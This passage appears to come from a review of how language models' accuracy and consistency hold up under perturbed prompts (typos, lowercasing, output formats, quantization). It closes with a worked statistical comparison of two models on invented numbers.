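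Larger models scored higher within each family. Gemma 3 rose from 75.9 to 79.5 between 4 and 12 billion parameters, and GPT OSS from 82.0 to 87.3 between 20 and 120 billion. The GPT 5 models also improved from Nano to Mini to 5.2, but GPT 5.2 is a later release, so size may not be the only cause. Size was a poor predictor of scores across families. For example, the two 8-billion-parameter models in the table are almost 20 points apart. Bogavelli and colleagues emphasize that Ministral beat GPT OSS 120B by 2.1 points, but the larger model's score had a standard deviation of 2.5 over the five runs, so this lead is uncertain.

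A different choice of perturbations could have produced a very different ranking. Among the nine models with published scores for individual output formats, Ministral scored highest for Markdown (96.3) and lowest for YAML (58.0), a plain-text format for structured data. GPT 4.1 was one of the models tested, but it also generated the data and judged the outputs, which may have favoured it.

Ayadi and colleagues studied model size together with quantization, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory. They tested 63 versions of the four LLaMA models in the table at the start of this section, with 2 to 16 bits per weight. On both clean and altered prompts, accuracy rose with the total number of bits (parameters times bits per weight). For a given total, 4-bit models usually did best, so a larger model at 4 bits usually made better use of memory than a smaller one at 16.

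Whether size predicted robustness depends on the measure. By PDR, each larger base model was more robust than the one before. By absolute drop in accuracy at intensity 4, robustness fell slightly with size from 1B to 8B, and only the 70B model was clearly better. The 70B model lost the least accuracy, but its uncertainty was the worst at separating right answers from wrong ones. On clean prompts, its AUC for this was 0.50, no better than chance, compared with 0.72 for the 8B model. At intensity 4, the figures were 0.56 and 0.69.

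Ayadi and colleagues conclude that quantization makes models more robust to natural perturbations. Their evidence supports this for the uncertainty estimates of some 4-bit models, but accuracy under perturbation only stayed close to the full-precision model's. They sampled outputs at a temperature of 0.7, which adds random variation. At the higher perturbation intensity, sixteen edits can leave a short trivia question hard to read, so those results may partly reflect lost meaning.

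Other studies also show that larger models within a family are often more robust, but that size improves robustness less reliably than it improves clean accuracy. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Gemma 3 12B lost slightly less accuracy than the 4B version (1.2 points against 1.3), but its negative log-likelihood rose more (by 0.017 against 0.007). In the Korean study, a 7.8-billion-parameter model lost more than a 2.4-billion-parameter model from the same family when letters within a syllable changed places.

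### A worked comparison

Suppose a company wants to know which of two hosted models handles careless typing better. All numbers in this example are invented. The company gives both models the same 1,000 questions with known answers. It tests one fixed perturbation, lowercasing, and one random perturbation, typos at a stated rate. The random seed for each question is computed from the question's ID, so both models receive the same misspelled text, but different questions get different typos.

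Each model answers the original, lowercase and typo versions of each question twice, in alternating order, for a total of 6,000 calls per model. The company also records how many questions lowercasing changed and how many answers the software couldn't read.

| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original | 84.0% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy, lowercase | 83.6% | 80.4% |
| Accuracy, typos | 78.0% | 77.4% |
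| Same answer, original run twice | 97% | 92% |
| Same answer, typo version run twice | 96% | 91% |
| Same answer, original and typo version | 90% | 88% |

Typos changed model A's answers more than model B's, although model B looks less robust in the last row. Model B's answers also vary more when the input stays the same. Subtracting each model's agreement between original and typo versions from its average agreement between repeated runs on the same input gives 6.5 points for model A and 3.5 for model B. Bellibatlu and colleagues advise against interpreting such a correction when agreement between repeated runs is below 90%, because an input change can then lower agreement only a little further. Both models are above 90%.

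Typos cost model A 6.0 points of accuracy and model B 3.6, a difference of 2.4 points. To put an interval on it, the company calculates for each question $i$

$$D_i=\big(\bar Y_{A,\text{original}}-\bar Y_{A,\text{typo}}\big)-\big(\bar Y_{B,\text{original}}-\bar Y_{B,\text{typo}}\big),$$

where each $\bar Y$ is the average of two runs. The 95% interval is the mean of $D_i$ plus or minus $1.96\,s_D/\sqrt{n}$, where $s_D$ is the standard deviation of $D_i$ and $n$ is the number of questions.

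Suppose the per-question drops have a variance of 0.08 for each model and a covariance of 0.03, because some typos cause errors in both. The variance of $D_i$ is then 0.08 + 0.08 − 2 × 0.03 = 0.10, and the standard error is 1.0 point. The interval runs from 0.4 to 4.4 points, so model B is probably more robust to these typos. If the models had answered different questions, there would be no covariance to subtract, and the interval would run from −0.1 to 4.9, which includes zero. Because every question has its own typos, the interval also accounts for the random choice of typos.

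Lowercasing reduced model A's score by 0.4 points and model B's by 0.6. With a variance of 0.065 for $D_i$, the interval on the difference is −1.8 to 1.4, so the test shows no clear difference between the models. Only typos separate them, and averaging the two perturbations into one score would have hidden this.

The company might still choose model A, which gets 78.0% of the misspelled questions right, against 77.4% for model B.
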